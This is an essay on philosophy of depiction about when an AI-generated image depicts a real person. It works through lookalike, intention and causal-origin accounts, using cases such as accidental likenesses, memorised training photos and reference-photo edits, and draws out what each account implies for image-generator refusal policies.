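# When a generated image depicts a real person, and what follows for refusals

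## The question and the terms it needs

A text-to-image generator is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description. Many of these pictures contain faces, and some of the faces belong, or seem to belong, to real people. Whether such an image depicts a real person depends on what makes any picture a picture of somebody. An ordinary studio portrait rarely raises the question, because the photograph looks like the sitter, the photographer meant to show the sitter, and the light that made the image reflected off the sitter's face. A generated image may meet only some of these conditions. It may look like a woman nobody asked for, or the request may name a man whose photograph the program never processed. Philosophers of art were arguing about resemblance, intention and causal origin well before such programs existed. Courts, legislatures and software companies now have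 to take positions on when an image depicts a real person.

Six cases keep the possibilities apart:

- Case A: a user asks for a named politician giving a speech, and the face comes out right.
- Case B: a user types the name of a neighbour who is not famous. The image shows a believable face, but it is a stranger's.
- Case C: a user asks for a smiling dentist, with nobody in mind. The program invents a face, and it happens to match a living woman whom the user has never seen and whose photographs played no part in training. This is a coincidental likeness.
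- Case D: a user describes someone without giving a name, and a famous face appears.
- Case E: a user uploads a photograph of a colleague (a reference photo) and asks for the same person on a beach.
- Case F: a user asks for a woman at a conference, and the program reproduces, almost exactly, a photograph of a real woman from its training data. Researchers call this memorisation.

Case A is routine. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety report on the image generator built into ChatGPT that year, says the model could in many instances depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. Case D appeared in tests of an earlier model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that a prototype sometimes responded to prompts such as "a famous pop-star" with the face of an actual celebrity. In the prototype's first trial, about 3,500 images (under 2.6 per cent) contained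 public figures, and users had not always named them. The card also gives an example that mixes A and D. A test prompt asked for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, and the system replaced his name with "a political leader", so the image model received only a description.

The GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI How DALL-E's Guardrails Made The Obamas White* documents something close to case B. Asked for several major American politicians, OpenAI's hosted DALL-E returned people with other faces, including a white Barack and Michelle Obama. Unlike in case B, these were public figures, and the GDELT Project blames the company's guardrails rather than a model that lacks the face. For case E, the programmer Simon Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes giving the model a picture of himself. The model garbled the lettering on his T-shirt and added a second earphone,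 but the man in the result was "very clearly me". The memorisation that case F needs is well documented. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered a near-exact copy of a training photograph of a named woman from an open image model. Case C is hypothetical for now, and how often either happens is an empirical question.

### How a prompt becomes a face

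Developers train image generators on captioned pictures. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a study of the errors these generators make, reports that large models usually train on billions of pictures, and that another model often writes the captions because good picture-caption pairs are hard to collect at that scale. This probably affects which names a generator learns. If the captioning model writes "a man in a grey suit at a lectern", the generator can learn about suits and lecterns from the photograph, but not the man's name.

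Most generators of the past few years learn by a method called diffusion, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The developers take a picture $x_0$ with its caption $c$ and add random noise $\epsilon$ to it, which gives a speckled version $x_t$, where $t$ marks the stage of noising. A neural network receives the speckled picture, the stage and the caption, and has to guess the noise. Call its guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes those numbers so as to shrink the squared error

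$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

averaged over the whole collection. A network can improve at this only by picking up what pictures with a given sort of caption tend to look like. Where thousands of captions contain a politician's name and the pictures beside them contain one face, the name helps to predict the face.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers, which the denoising network uses at every step as it gradually removes the noise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers, where features of the half-finished image interact with features of the text. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works on a compressed version of the image to save computation and expands the result at the end. The picture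 also depends on the starting noise, so a user who asks twenty times for a smiling dentist, with different noise each time, can expect twenty different dentists, and neither the user nor the prompt has specified any of their faces.

A second family of generators, autoregressive models, does not use diffusion. *RubricRL* (2025) describes these models as treating an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model treats text, and handling words and images in a single network. OpenAI's 2025 generator belongs to this family, whereas DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 use diffusion. The difference seems minor for the question of who is in the picture, since both families learn the link between a name and a face in training.

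After training, the network stores the adjusted numbers, not the photographs. Whether it can produce a given face depends a good deal on how often that face appeared in the training data. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, observe that a model trained on diverse pictures of many people tends to produce average or indistinct faces that blend their traits. Given enough pictures of one person, it can show that person in settings where they were never photographed. Public datasets contain many labelled pictures of public figures and few of private individuals, which usually explains why A and B turn out differently.

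Editing a reference photo works differently, because the user supplies the photograph with the request. The model can therefore depict someone who was not in its training data and whose name the user doesn't know. In inpainting, the user masks off part of a photograph and the model fills the gap to suit a prompt, which can give an unaltered face a new body or background. Bariach and colleagues also describe adapters that carry a face from one photo into another. Newer systems accept whole images alongside text, and OpenAI (2025) advertised that its GPT-Image-1.5 model keeps facial likeness consistent from edit to edit.

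A third way to depict a real person is further training, in which a user takes a finished open model and continues its training on photographs of one person, paired with a label. Methods include LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and Google's DreamBooth. The label then works in prompts as a politician's name does in case A. Unlike an edit, further training changes the model or gives it an add-on, and the user can pass the result to others, who then need no photograph. Bariach and colleagues point to Civitai, a website where people exchange such customised models, some tagged "Celebrity".

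A fourth, more recent route is search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode in which the system searches the web while it prepares an image, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash image* can draw on the results of an image search. In principle, a photograph found this way could shape a generated face even if it was neither in the training data nor uploaded by the user.

### Depiction, likeness, sense and reference

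Depiction is representation by means of a picture. Hopkins (2021), in *Depiction*, states the puzzle about it using a picture of a horse. The picture and a written description of the horse are both flat surfaces covered with marks. The written marks are arbitrary, since any other word could replace "leg" if everyone used it the same way, but the marks in the picture have to let viewers see a horse in them.

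A picture can look like something without depicting it. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, remarks that he can see a friend's face in a portrait by Pontormo, the sixteenth-century Florentine painter. The portrait depicts the nobleman who sat for it, not the friend. Case C is similar, except that nobody sat for the generated face, so there is no sitter for the image to depict instead.

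"Likeness" is a useful separate word for what the Pontormo and the friend do share. A likeness consists of the features of an image by which viewers can recognise a particular person, and an image can bear someone's likeness whether or not it depicts them. Bariach and colleagues, drawing on court cases, define a likeness as a visual depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is apt to leave viewers unsure whether it represents that person. Their definition suits an inventory of harms, but it is less useful here because it treats every likeness as a depiction, and the dispute is about whether a recognisable face is enough to make an image a depiction.

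"Depicts" is ambiguous. Someone who says that a painting depicts a queen may mean that it portrays a particular monarch, or only that it shows a woman wearing a crown. The philosopher John Hyman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) summarises, separates these meanings using the distinction between sense and reference that the logician Gottlob Frege drew for language. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but different senses, because they present it differently. Hyman's example is a pair of portraits that both refer to Tolstoy but differ in sense. Ivan Kramskoy's, from 1873, shows a dark-haired man seated in a black smock, and Ilya Repin's, from 1901, shows a grey-haired man standing in a white one. A picture can also have a sense but no reference, as when an illustrator draws a horse but no particular horse.

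Hyman insists on this because he thinks resemblance explains the sense of a picture but not its reference. A round coin seen from an angle has an elliptical outline, so the patch of canvas that depicts it must also be elliptical, whatever the painter had in mind. No similar rule connects the shapes on Repin's canvas to Tolstoy rather than to another old man with the same beard.

Steenhagen (2020), in *Sense and Reference of Pictures*, calls the argument a bluff. We can use "represents" in a single sense and still say that both paintings represent Tolstoy and only one represents a man in a black smock. Their contents partly overlap, and nobody expects a few words to describe everything a picture represents. Bertrand Russell rejected Frege's distinction for language, and that was not an elementary blunder. This seems right about what a theory of depiction must contain. But Steenhagen grants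 that calling a painting a picture of Tolstoy refers to a man, whereas calling it a picture of a seated figure need not refer to anybody, and that difference is enough for generated images. "What sort of person does this show?" and "Which person, if any?" remain different questions. In case C, anyone can answer the first question about the dentist by looking, so the dispute is over the second.

### Seeing-in and the standard of correctness

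The philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the experience Hopkins has in mind its usual name, seeing-in. A viewer who sees a bison in a painted surface is aware of the surface and at the same time discerns a bison in front of it or behind it. Wollheim took these to be two aspects of one experience. Seeing-in does not require a picture. Leonardo advised painters to look for landscapes and battles in the stains on old walls, and painters can see such scenes there even though the stains don't depict anything.

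Seeing-in happens too easily to explain depiction on its own, as the cases of the stain and Newall's friend show. Wollheim added a standard of correctness to determine which of the things a viewer could see in a surface is the right one to see. In his example, the members of a community already see things in surfaces, and one of them marks a surface so that the others will see a bison in it. If they can, the community from then on treats seeing a bison as correct and seeing something else, or nothing, as a mistake. Only then does the surface represent a bison. In Newall's summary of the theory, a surface depicts a thing if and only if viewers can see the thing in it and its maker intends them to.

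The second condition combines two claims, and one can accept the first without the second. The first claim is that pictures need a standard of correctness. Newall argues that a wide range of theories need one, including those that explain depiction by a viewer's ability to recognise things rather than by a special experience, because an old portrait can trigger recognition of the wrong person just as it can prompt the wrong experience. The second claim is that the maker's intention sets the standard, and theorists disagree about this. Dominic Lopes holds that the source of the information in the picture sets it. Newall holds that the maker's intention sets it for paintings and drawings, while whatever stood before the camera sets it for photographs.

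Newall also imagines a community that decides by popular vote what a painter's picture depicts. No known culture does this, but he thinks it is possible. He concludes that a standard of correctness is something like a convention, which people follow because of what they use a kind of picture for. They use paintings to communicate what the painter meant and photographs to document what was there. It is not obvious which of these uses a generated image has. It may pass for a photograph although no camera took it. Its user wrote a sentence instead of drawing, the developers never saw that sentence, and a chat program may have rewritten it before the image was generated.

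### Why a refusal depends on the answer

A company that forbids sexual images of real people, for example, needs a program that can tell when an image is of a real person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, warns that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, make for more convincing fakes of real people, and it describes checks on the request, on any picture the user uploads and on the finished image. A text request may contain a name but no face, and the face in a finished image doesn't show what the user meant by it or which training photographs shaped it. If looking like someone is enough, the program must compare the finished face with a collection of real people's faces. If the user's intention decides, it must interpret the request, and if the face's origin decides, the company must keep track of photographs. With the wrong test, the program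 will release images it should have stopped or refuse people who asked for nothing improper. OpenAI measured both errors for its 2025 generator, using prompts from human testers across all kinds of forbidden content. When the company let the chat model refuse requests, in addition to using filters around the generator, the rate at which the system avoided forbidden output rose from 95.5 to 97.1 per cent, but the rate at which it avoided refusing legitimate requests fell from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent.

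## The view that an image shows whoever it looks like

Suppose the smiling dentist of case C appears in an advertisement for a clinic that cheats its patients. A real dentist has the same face, and her patients start to cancel. She can truthfully tell them that nobody asked for a picture of her and that her photographs played no part in making it. But they recognised her before they knew how the picture was made, and most of them will never hear the explanation. An employer who finds a generated picture of a job applicant at a violent rally also sees the picture without the prompt, as does a voter who sees one of a candidate pocketing an envelope. If one user typed the candidate's name and another typed "man taking a bribe", and the two pictures happened to be identical, the candidate would lose the same votes from either. Because the harm is the same, one might conclude that both are pictures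 of the candidate.

The way people ordinarily understand pictures also supports this view. Hopkins observes in *The Speaking Image* that a viewer who can understand some pictures can understand nearly all of them, needing only to know what the depicted things look like. By contrast, knowing what dogs look like does not help anyone guess the French word for "dog". If a face is all a viewer needs to work out who is in a picture, perhaps the face is also what makes it a picture of that person.

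The patients' reaction shows only whom they took the picture to depict, and they may have been mistaken. The argument works only if being recognisable as someone is enough for a picture to depict them. Several philosophers base their theories of depiction on resemblance or recognition, but almost all of them add a further condition, which the dentist's picture usually doesn't meet.

### Resemblance in shape

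Hyman's theory is the most exact of them. It generalises from the tilted coin to the claim that the shape of a region in a picture is identical to the occlusion shape of whatever the region depicts. An object's occlusion shape is the flat cross-section of the cone of light that runs from the object to a viewer's eye. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this match depends on optics, not on the viewer's psychology.

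Hyman's principle covers only part of a picture's sense, since viewers also need their ability to recognise bearded men to get from the shapes to a bearded man. Hyman thinks the artist's intention normally determines which man the picture shows, so he offers little support for settling who is in an image by examining the image alone. Even if the generated dentist matched the living woman in every contour, Hyman's principle would imply only that the picture shows a face of that shape.

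Hopkins uses what appears to be the same property. He calls it outline shape and takes the idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Someone looking down a railway line sees that the rails are parallel, but in some sense they seem to converge. Reid's explanation is that the farther away two opposite points on the rails are, the closer together their directions from the eye are. An object's outline shape from a given point is the set of directions from that point to the object's visible parts. Direction does not depend on depth, so marks on flat paper can have the same outline shape as a solid pyramid.

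Hopkins does not require that they actually share it. What he requires is that viewers experience the marks as resembling the object in outline shape. The two usually go together, but not always. A straight stick half under water looks bent, so an artist who wants to capture its look has to draw a bent line. His full definition is that a picture $P$ depicts an object $O$ if and only if

1. viewers can see $O$ in $P$, which means that they experience $P$ as resembling $O$ in outline shape, and
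2. either they can do so because someone intended them to, or $P$ has the right sort of causal connection to $O$, as a photograph has to whatever was in front of the camera.

The second condition is Hopkins's version of the standard of correctness. The dentist's picture meets the first condition for anyone who knows the woman but fails the second, because nobody meant viewers to see her in it and no camera connects her to it.

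Catharine Abell gives intention an earlier role. She allows different pictures to resemble their objects in different respects. A line drawing may match its subject in shape, and a painting in the way neighbouring colours affect each other. On her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, a resemblance counts towards what a picture depicts only if its maker intended it, intended it to bring the object to viewers' minds, and intended this to work partly because viewers recognise that intention. Together, the resemblances that count must capture the object's overall appearance well enough for viewers to tell it from things they would not ordinarily confuse it with. Unlike Hyman, Abell aims to explain sense and reference together, so her theory applies directly to which person a picture shows. It excludes the dentist in case C because the user had no intention concerning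 her. It also seems to exclude the neighbour in case B, because the stranger's face in the image does not capture how the neighbour looks, whatever the user wanted.

### Recognition

Flint Schier's theory comes closer to what the lookalike view needs. He starts from what he calls natural generativity. Someone who has interpreted one picture of a given kind can interpret new ones without further instruction, as long as they can recognise the things depicted. Holbo (2011), in *Picturing and Poe's Ligeia*, reduces the theory to a single convention, that a picture means whatever viewers naturally recognise in it. In Schier's formulation, a picture of $O$ is precisely something that can trigger the interpreter's ability to recognise $O$. The generated dentist triggers the patients' ability to recognise their dentist, so if this formulation were the whole theory, the advertisement would contain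 a picture of her.

Dominic Lopes developed Schier's idea, and Hopkins divides the result into two claims. The first is that people can understand a picture of a blackbird if and only if they can recognise a blackbird. The second is that the two abilities rely on much of the same mental processing. Hopkins accepts something close to the first claim but doubts that the second explains it, because recognition theorists posit exactly as much shared processing as the first claim requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a related complaint. Almost everyone agrees that pictures engage our powers of recognition, but theorists differ over why a flat surface can engage them, and an appeal to recognition alone does not explain this.

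These complaints, whether or not they succeed, concern how pictures work in general. They don't settle whether being recognisable as someone is enough to make a picture depict that person. Lopes thinks it isn't, because he judges correctness by the source of a picture's information, and none of the information in the dentist's picture came from the dentist. Schier also goes beyond recognition, giving several chapters to the role of pictures in communication. A defender of the lookalike view has to accept Schier's sentence about triggering recognition but reject both Lopes's standard and Schier's appeal to communication.

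### Four objections

Nelson Goodman, whose *Languages of Art* (1968) did much to discredit resemblance theories, attacked a blunt version of them: "A depicts B if and only if A appreciably resembles B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of his opponents had proposed this formula, but it is a fair statement of the lookalike view. Write $R(a,b)$ for "$a$ resembles $b$" and $D(a,b)$ for "$a$ depicts $b$". Resemblance is reflexive, since everything resembles itself:

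$$R(a,a) \text{ for every } a.$$

It is also symmetric:

$$\text{if } R(a,b), \text{ then } R(b,a).$$

Resemblance is reflexive and symmetric, but depiction is neither. Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington depicts the duke, but it does not depict itself, and the duke does not depict the portrait. So depiction and resemblance are different relations. Goodman adds that a copy of the portrait resembles the original far more closely than either resembles the duke, yet the copy is not a picture of the original.

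Resemblance theorists usually reply that resemblance explains why a portrait represents in the way pictures do, rather than in the way a written description does. It was never meant to explain why the portrait represents anything at all. Similarly, the word "now" refers to a time but no time refers to it, and simultaneity, a symmetric relation, can still explain which time it refers to. This reply answers Goodman, but it does not help the lookalike view, because something other than resemblance must still explain why the picture represents anything.

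Anyone interested only in images of people can give a simpler reply by restricting the formula so that $a$ is always an image and $b$ always a person. No image is a person, so this excludes the cases in which a thing depicts itself, a sitter depicts a portrait, or a copy depicts its original. Goodman's logical point holds against the general formula but not against the restricted one.

Identical twins are a harder case, and the restriction doesn't help with them. Suppose an artist paints Anna, who has an identical twin, Beth. The painting resembles both equally, so if resemblance determines whom it depicts, it depicts both women or neither. But it is a portrait of Anna. Newall mentions twins in a note on resemblance theories, and his example of the friend in the Pontormo raises the same problem for recognition theories. A finer comparison might distinguish the sisters in a given case, by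 a mole or the set of an eyebrow, but the portrait was of Anna before anyone looked for such differences, and it would still have been of her if there had been none.

The alternative is to accept that the picture shows both. This is hard to believe of a painting, but less absurd for a generated face, which has no sitter with a better claim than anyone else. The number of people depicted then has no obvious limit. Jordan Suchow and Necdet Gürkan argue that every well-made synthetic portrait is practically indistinguishable from some past, present or future person. If they are right, no generator can produce a picture of an imaginary human being. Oddly, Goodman's view has a similar consequence. He thought that what a picture stands for depends only on its colours and the rules of its symbol system, and critics objected that a portrait would then portray everyone who fitted it.

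In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawls over a patch of sand and, by pure chance, leaves a track that looks like a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. Blumson (2014), in *Depiction and Intention*, thinks we should not call the track a picture of Churchill, though he admits it is tempting. The ant had no intention concerning Churchill, and only resemblance links the track to him. Blumson compares a track that happens to spell "Churchill wins". Readers of English can understand the words, but the ant has not told anyone that Churchill won. He suggests that the temptation may come from our familiarity with a standard way of drawing Churchill. If the track had instead resembled a politician whom cartoonists have no standard way of drawing, nothing would be left to make it a picture of him.

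Case C resembles the ant's track in the respect that matters, since a process that took no account of a particular person produced that person's face. But the sand shows a face only once someone sees one in it, whereas developers build and train a generator to produce pictures, and the user asked for a picture of a dentist. So the generated image has a sense, and the ant's example bears only on its reference. Someone can supply a reference later. Blumson allows that an artist who exhibits spade-shaped driftwood so that visitors will see a spade turns it into a depiction. By the same reasoning, a user who notices that the invented dentist looks like a colleague and posts the image under the colleague's name makes it a picture of the colleague without altering it.

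Schier himself supplied an awkward case for recognition theories. He imagines seeing a canvas that looks blank and, to his surprise, feeling inclined to say that it represents Marilyn Monroe. Other people have the same inclination, but only if they can recognise Monroe in life or on film. The canvas therefore triggers their ability to recognise her, and nobody has taught them to associate it with her. Few people would call it a picture of Monroe. Holbo speculates that some feature viewers don't notice might set off the brain cells that respond to Monroe. But those cells may also respond to her printed name, so the canvas could be working like a word that viewers read without realising it. He tentatively concludes that natural generativity is not enough to make something a picture.

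One can repair the theory by requiring the shapes on the surface to correspond to the shapes of a face, as Hyman's principle does. Most generated portraits would easily meet this requirement, because they plainly show a face. The canvas therefore shows that Schier's sentence is incomplete as a theory of pictures, but it is only a weak objection to the lookalike view of portraits. Holbo raises a further worry that does apply to portraits. If my capacity to pick out Monroe responds to both Monroe and the canvas, it is unclear why it should count as a capacity to recognise her rather than Monroe-or-the-canvas. Similarly, a patient's capacity to recognise the dentist also responds to the dentist's double. We can call that response a mistake only if we have some other reason for saying whom the capacity is for.

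### Whose recognition counts

Viewers also disagree with one another. Suchow and Gürkan (2023), in *Coincidental Generation*, point out that a portrait may satisfy someone who knows the sitter moderately well but look wrong to a closer acquaintance. The loosest standard they describe counts an image as a good likeness if any viewer would accept it as one, and the strictest only if the viewer who knows the person most intimately would. A standard based on a typical viewer's judgment falls between the two.

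The any-viewer standard is always the loosest, because anyone who recognises the person, including his mother, counts as a viewer. Under it, a picture shows someone if even one confused stranger thinks it does. Either of the other two standards can be met when the other is not. A mother may reject a face because the smile is wrong, even though it fools her son's colleagues, and she may recognise him in a blurred figure, seen from behind, when they do not.

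For private people, the "typical viewer" standard makes sense only if it means a typical viewer among those who know the person. Suchow and Gürkan cite an estimate that people know about 5,000 faces on average. A randomly chosen member of the public has almost certainly never seen the dentist, and if that person were the judge, practically no private individual could have a likeness. For a president, the people who know the face are nearly the same group as the general public. For the dentist, they might be a few thousand patients, neighbours and former classmates, and whoever applies the standard has to decide how well they must know her. Courts that ask whether a person is recognisable have to make similar choices.

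Theories of depiction don't settle which viewers count either. Lopes defines a picture partly by whether "a suitably equipped perceiver" could identify its source. Roy Harris quotes that phrase in a sceptical review and wonders whether most of us are equipped at all. Hopkins gives more guidance in discussing medieval pictures of cities, where buildings seem to modern eyes to stand on top of one another. The original audience may not have seen them that way, and if they saw what the artist meant them to see, that is what the picture depicts. But this gives priority to the artist's intended audience, so it relies on intention, which the lookalike view was supposed to do without. It also fits generated images poorly, because a user may make a picture only for themselves and then lose control of who sees it.

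A defender could instead say that who an image depicts depends on the viewer, so that the advertisement depicts the dentist for her patients and no one in particular for everyone else. That is consistent, but a company deciding whether to refuse an image would still have to choose which viewers' answer to act on.

Suchow and Gürkan avoid the difficulty by asking whether a synthetic photograph contains a person's likeness from the relevant viewer's point of view, rather than whether it depicts that person. They understand depicting as a visual way of referring to someone, and such a photograph is meant to refer to nobody. They still worry about accidental lookalikes, and they think the choice of standard should depend on what is at stake. Where privacy is critical, it may matter that no viewer mistakes the synthetic face for the person, while elsewhere it may be enough that a typical viewer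 would not reasonably do so. This seems a better way to describe the dentist's complaint. She loses patients because they confuse the face in the advertisement with hers. She could object to this, and a company could have a rule against it, without anyone having to hold that the clinic published a picture of her.

### Caricature and stylised faces

Photographic similarity is a poor measure of likeness. Suchow and Gürkan remark that a photorealistic portrait can match a person in every respect but one and still fail as a likeness, while one of Al Hirschfeld's simple line caricatures of Broadway performers may differ from the person almost everywhere and be a better likeness than any photograph. The lookalike view therefore has to rest on whether people recognise the person. A program that checks generated images only for photographic closeness to a real face could allow a cartoon that everyone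 recognises.

Resemblance theories can account for caricature, but they become less simple. In Hopkins's example, viewers experience the marks of a caricature as resembling Tony Blair with distorted features, which is how the picture depicts him. Stick figures need a different treatment. A viewer may see a very thin man with a balloon for a head but discount the thinness and the balloon, guessing that the maker wanted a quick drawing and had no interest in showing a deformed man. When a generated cartoon resembles someone by accident, there may be no such purpose to guess at. If the invented dentist has enormous teeth, nobody can say whether they exaggerate a real woman's teeth or belong to an imaginary woman.

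There is also a limit to how far a picture can distort its subject and still depict it. Blumson's *Intentionality and Inexistence*, a later chapter of the same book, borrows an example from the philosopher David Kaplan. The police draw a wanted poster for a criminal they believe is tall, dark and bearded, but he is short, blond and clean-shaven. Blumson holds that the poster still represents him. Hopkins says that an artist can show a blackbird as larger and fiercer than it is, but that a picture with only the looks of an eagle depicts an eagle. This suggests that the police have referred to the criminal without depicting him. The lookalike view also implies that the poster doesn't depict him, which is fairly plausible here because nobody could use it to find him. The neighbour in case B is in much the same position as the criminal.

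Captions are a further problem for the view that looks alone settle whom an image shows. Lopes argues that if viewers are to work out what a picture depicts by noticing a resemblance, they must be able to notice it "without first knowing" what the picture depicts. With a rough or stylised face, they often can't. A reader may see nothing familiar in a cartoon until someone says which minister it is, and then find the likeness obvious. So a user who puts a real name under a vague generated face may be responsible for much of the resemblance that other people then see in it.

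## The view that an image shows whoever its maker meant

Anna's portrait is of Anna, and not of her identical twin Beth, because the painter meant to paint Anna. Ludwig Wittgenstein, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called intention the "obvious, and correct, answer" to the question of what makes a portrait the portrait of so-and-so. Intention also explains how a portrait can be inaccurate. If a painter mistakenly gives Anna the wrong chin, the result is an inaccurate picture of Anna rather than an accurate picture of a stranger who has that chin.

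Goodman disagreed. He granted that people's intentions usually play a part in creating systems of symbols, as they do in building bridges, but he thought that "we can study the results independently of the thoughts of the makers". An inspector can find out how much weight a bridge will bear without asking what the engineer thought. But inspecting Anna's portrait won't show that it isn't of Beth, and if the marks alone determine whom a picture depicts, it is hard to see how a painter could get a sitter's face wrong.

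Intention isn't enough, though. Blumson, in *Depiction and Intention*, imagines a deluded man who scribbles, convinced that the scribble resembles a mountain landscape in Tibet and that others will see what he means. He has not drawn Tibet, despite intending to. Wollheim's rule allows for this by letting the artist's intentions set the standard of correctness only "in so far as they are fulfilled". For an image to show a certain person, its maker must mean that person, and viewers must be able to see that person in it.

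The rule seems to classify the easier cases correctly. It counts the image in case A as a picture of the politician and, like Abell's theory, excludes the neighbour in case B and the dentist in case C.

Critics have objected that a sentence can mean something its speaker did not intend, and that the same should be true of a picture. *Triangulating Depiction* (Marchetti, 2025) grounds pictures in conventions and norms as well as authorial intentions, which leaves room for a picture to depart from what its maker had in mind. The objection matters more for generated images, where a user writes one sentence and a program makes the picture, than for paintings. A painter can see and correct slips on the canvas, so the finished painting seldom differs much from what the painter meant.

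### How much control a maker needs

Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, defends the intentional standard for deepfakes, by which he means pictures and videos that deep-learning programs produce, either by altering existing footage or by generating something new. He argues that an ordinary photograph or video shows the scene the camera recorded, whatever its producer wanted, whereas the creator of a deepfake has control over the result similar to that of someone who draws or paints. He concludes that a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to. He thinks his claims can be extended to images from programs such as DALL-E.

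He also concludes that a deepfake can inform viewers only indirectly, as a sentence or a drawing does, because they have to make assumptions about what its creator wanted to communicate. A video gives them direct access to what happened, but since the two can look alike, viewers no longer know which standard to apply and may treat something a person made up as if a camera had recorded it.

The argument from control is convincing for a face swap. Someone who puts a senator's face onto an actor's body chooses the senator, chooses the footage and can redo the work until it looks right. Case E is similar, since the user picks the photograph. With a text prompt, the user's control depends on the request. Someone who asks for a smiling dentist controls the smile and the white coat but not the face. Someone who types a famous name controls whose face appears, though not details such as the creases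 around the eyes. Typing the name of a neighbour who isn't famous gives the user no control over the face.

Blumson notes that the intentions that matter are mostly tacit, like those of a person driving or walking. This helps the intentionalist, because a maker then need not have planned every feature. But a tacit intention still has to guide what the person does, as it does when a driver steers round a bend she has never thought about. A user who just wants a picture of a dentist has no intention, even a tacit one, that could guide the image towards a particular person.

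Newall makes this more precise. He thinks both of his standards, the maker's intention for paintings and the object before the camera for photographs, follow from one rule: a picture depicts what its method of manufacture can reliably convey about its subject. Painting reliably conveys what a skilled painter wants to convey and little else, and a camera reliably conveys what was in front of it. Newall sets digitally manipulated photographs aside, but his rule extends naturally to prompts. A generator that has learned a politician's face reliably turns the intention to show that politician into a picture of the politician, but it does not do this for the neighbour. The rule therefore supports the intentional standard in case A but not in case B, although the two users did exactly the same thing.

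Other philosophers think that prompting involves too little intention to count. P. D. Magnus, in the blog post *can ai let me see karl marx* (2022), compares a photograph of Marx with an image that Midjourney, an image generator, made from a prompt containing his name. Light from Marx's face began the process that led to the photograph, but people also chose at each stage to preserve his image, including Magnus, who kept the face in the frame when he cropped a scan of it. He finds "none of that intentionality" in the Midjourney image. This seems too strong. A user who types "Karl Marx", looks at a dozen results and keeps the one that most resembles him makes the same sort of choice as Magnus did when cropping, and arguably a more important one, since the discarded images might have looked like somebody else.

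### Faces that nobody meant

Many philosophers hold that a picture depicts an object only if its maker had a relevant intention about that object. In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) makes the most direct case against this intentional standard, arguing that synthetic images are strong counterexamples. If that is right, an image can depict something its maker had no such intention about.

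Case D is a possible counterexample. A prototype of DALL·E 3 sometimes responded to "a famous pop-star" with the face of an actual celebrity. If the face were unmistakable, most people would call the result a picture of that singer, even though the user did not have her in mind and may never have heard of her. Case F is even harder for the intentionalist to explain. The user asked for a woman at a conference, and the program reproduced a photograph of a real woman almost exactly. If an image can depict someone only when the user intends it to, this near-copy of her photograph does not depict her.

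Wanting a picture of some pop star or other is different from wanting a picture of a particular one. So although the user intended to show a famous pop star, and the singer is one, an intentionalist can't conclude from this that the user intended to show the singer. When a magazine editor asks an illustrator for "a pop star", the illustrator may decide to draw a particular singer, and that intention then determines whom the drawing shows. No person made that decision in the prototype's case.

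Another reply is that someone can form the intention later, as Blumson's artist does on exhibiting the driftwood. A user who recognises the singer and keeps the image for that reason may turn it into a picture of her. This works less well if the user doesn't recognise her and posts the image as a generic pop star, when many strangers would see at once who it was. The reply is also awkward for a company deciding whether to release an image, because nobody has yet seen the image and formed an intention about it.

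The remaining option is to deny that the image depicts her. Blumson accepts a similar conclusion about a dropped camera that automatically takes and develops a photograph of a foot, which nobody ever notices. He holds that the photograph doesn't depict the foot, but does represent it the way a footprint does, by being caused by it. He could treat the memorised photograph similarly. The singer's case is less clear, because her face reached the image through many training photographs at once. Either way, a company's rule against pictures "depicting" real people would not cover an almost perfect photograph of one.

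Masotti thinks three options remain: a theory of depiction that doesn't require intention, a revised theory that does, or the conclusion that synthetic images depict nothing. He finds none of them satisfactory. Theories without intention also face counterexamples from synthetic images, and he doubts the revised intentionalist accounts he considers. His case against intention as a necessary condition seems strong if one shares the ordinary judgment that the picture shows the singer, but someone willing to give up that judgment can keep the condition.

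### Whose intention counts

A revised theory could still tie depiction to intention, but to the intention of someone other than the user, such as the developers. Hopkins argued in his 1998 book that an accidental photograph satisfies the intentional standard because the camera's designer intended the camera to depict whatever it pointed at. Similarly, a developer might intend the generator to depict whomever a prompt names, or whoever appears in its output.

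Newall thinks this asks too much of the designer. Adults and children in every culture understand photographs, but only scholars know the wording of Louis Daguerre's patent for his early photographic process. And if Daguerre had wanted photographs to show only what the operator meant them to, people would still understand accidental ones as they do now. Blumson adds the case of a camera that forms by a random collision of materials in space and takes pictures at regular intervals. Its pictures would seem to depict what was in front of it, although nobody designed it.

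This difficulty is worse for image generators, whose developers often intend that certain people not appear. If the GDELT Project is right that OpenAI's guardrails produced the images of a white Barack and Michelle Obama, then the user meant the Obamas, but OpenAI had set up the program to show someone else. If whom an image depicts depended on the developer's intention, a company could change whom its images depict by changing its policy, without changing how any image looks.

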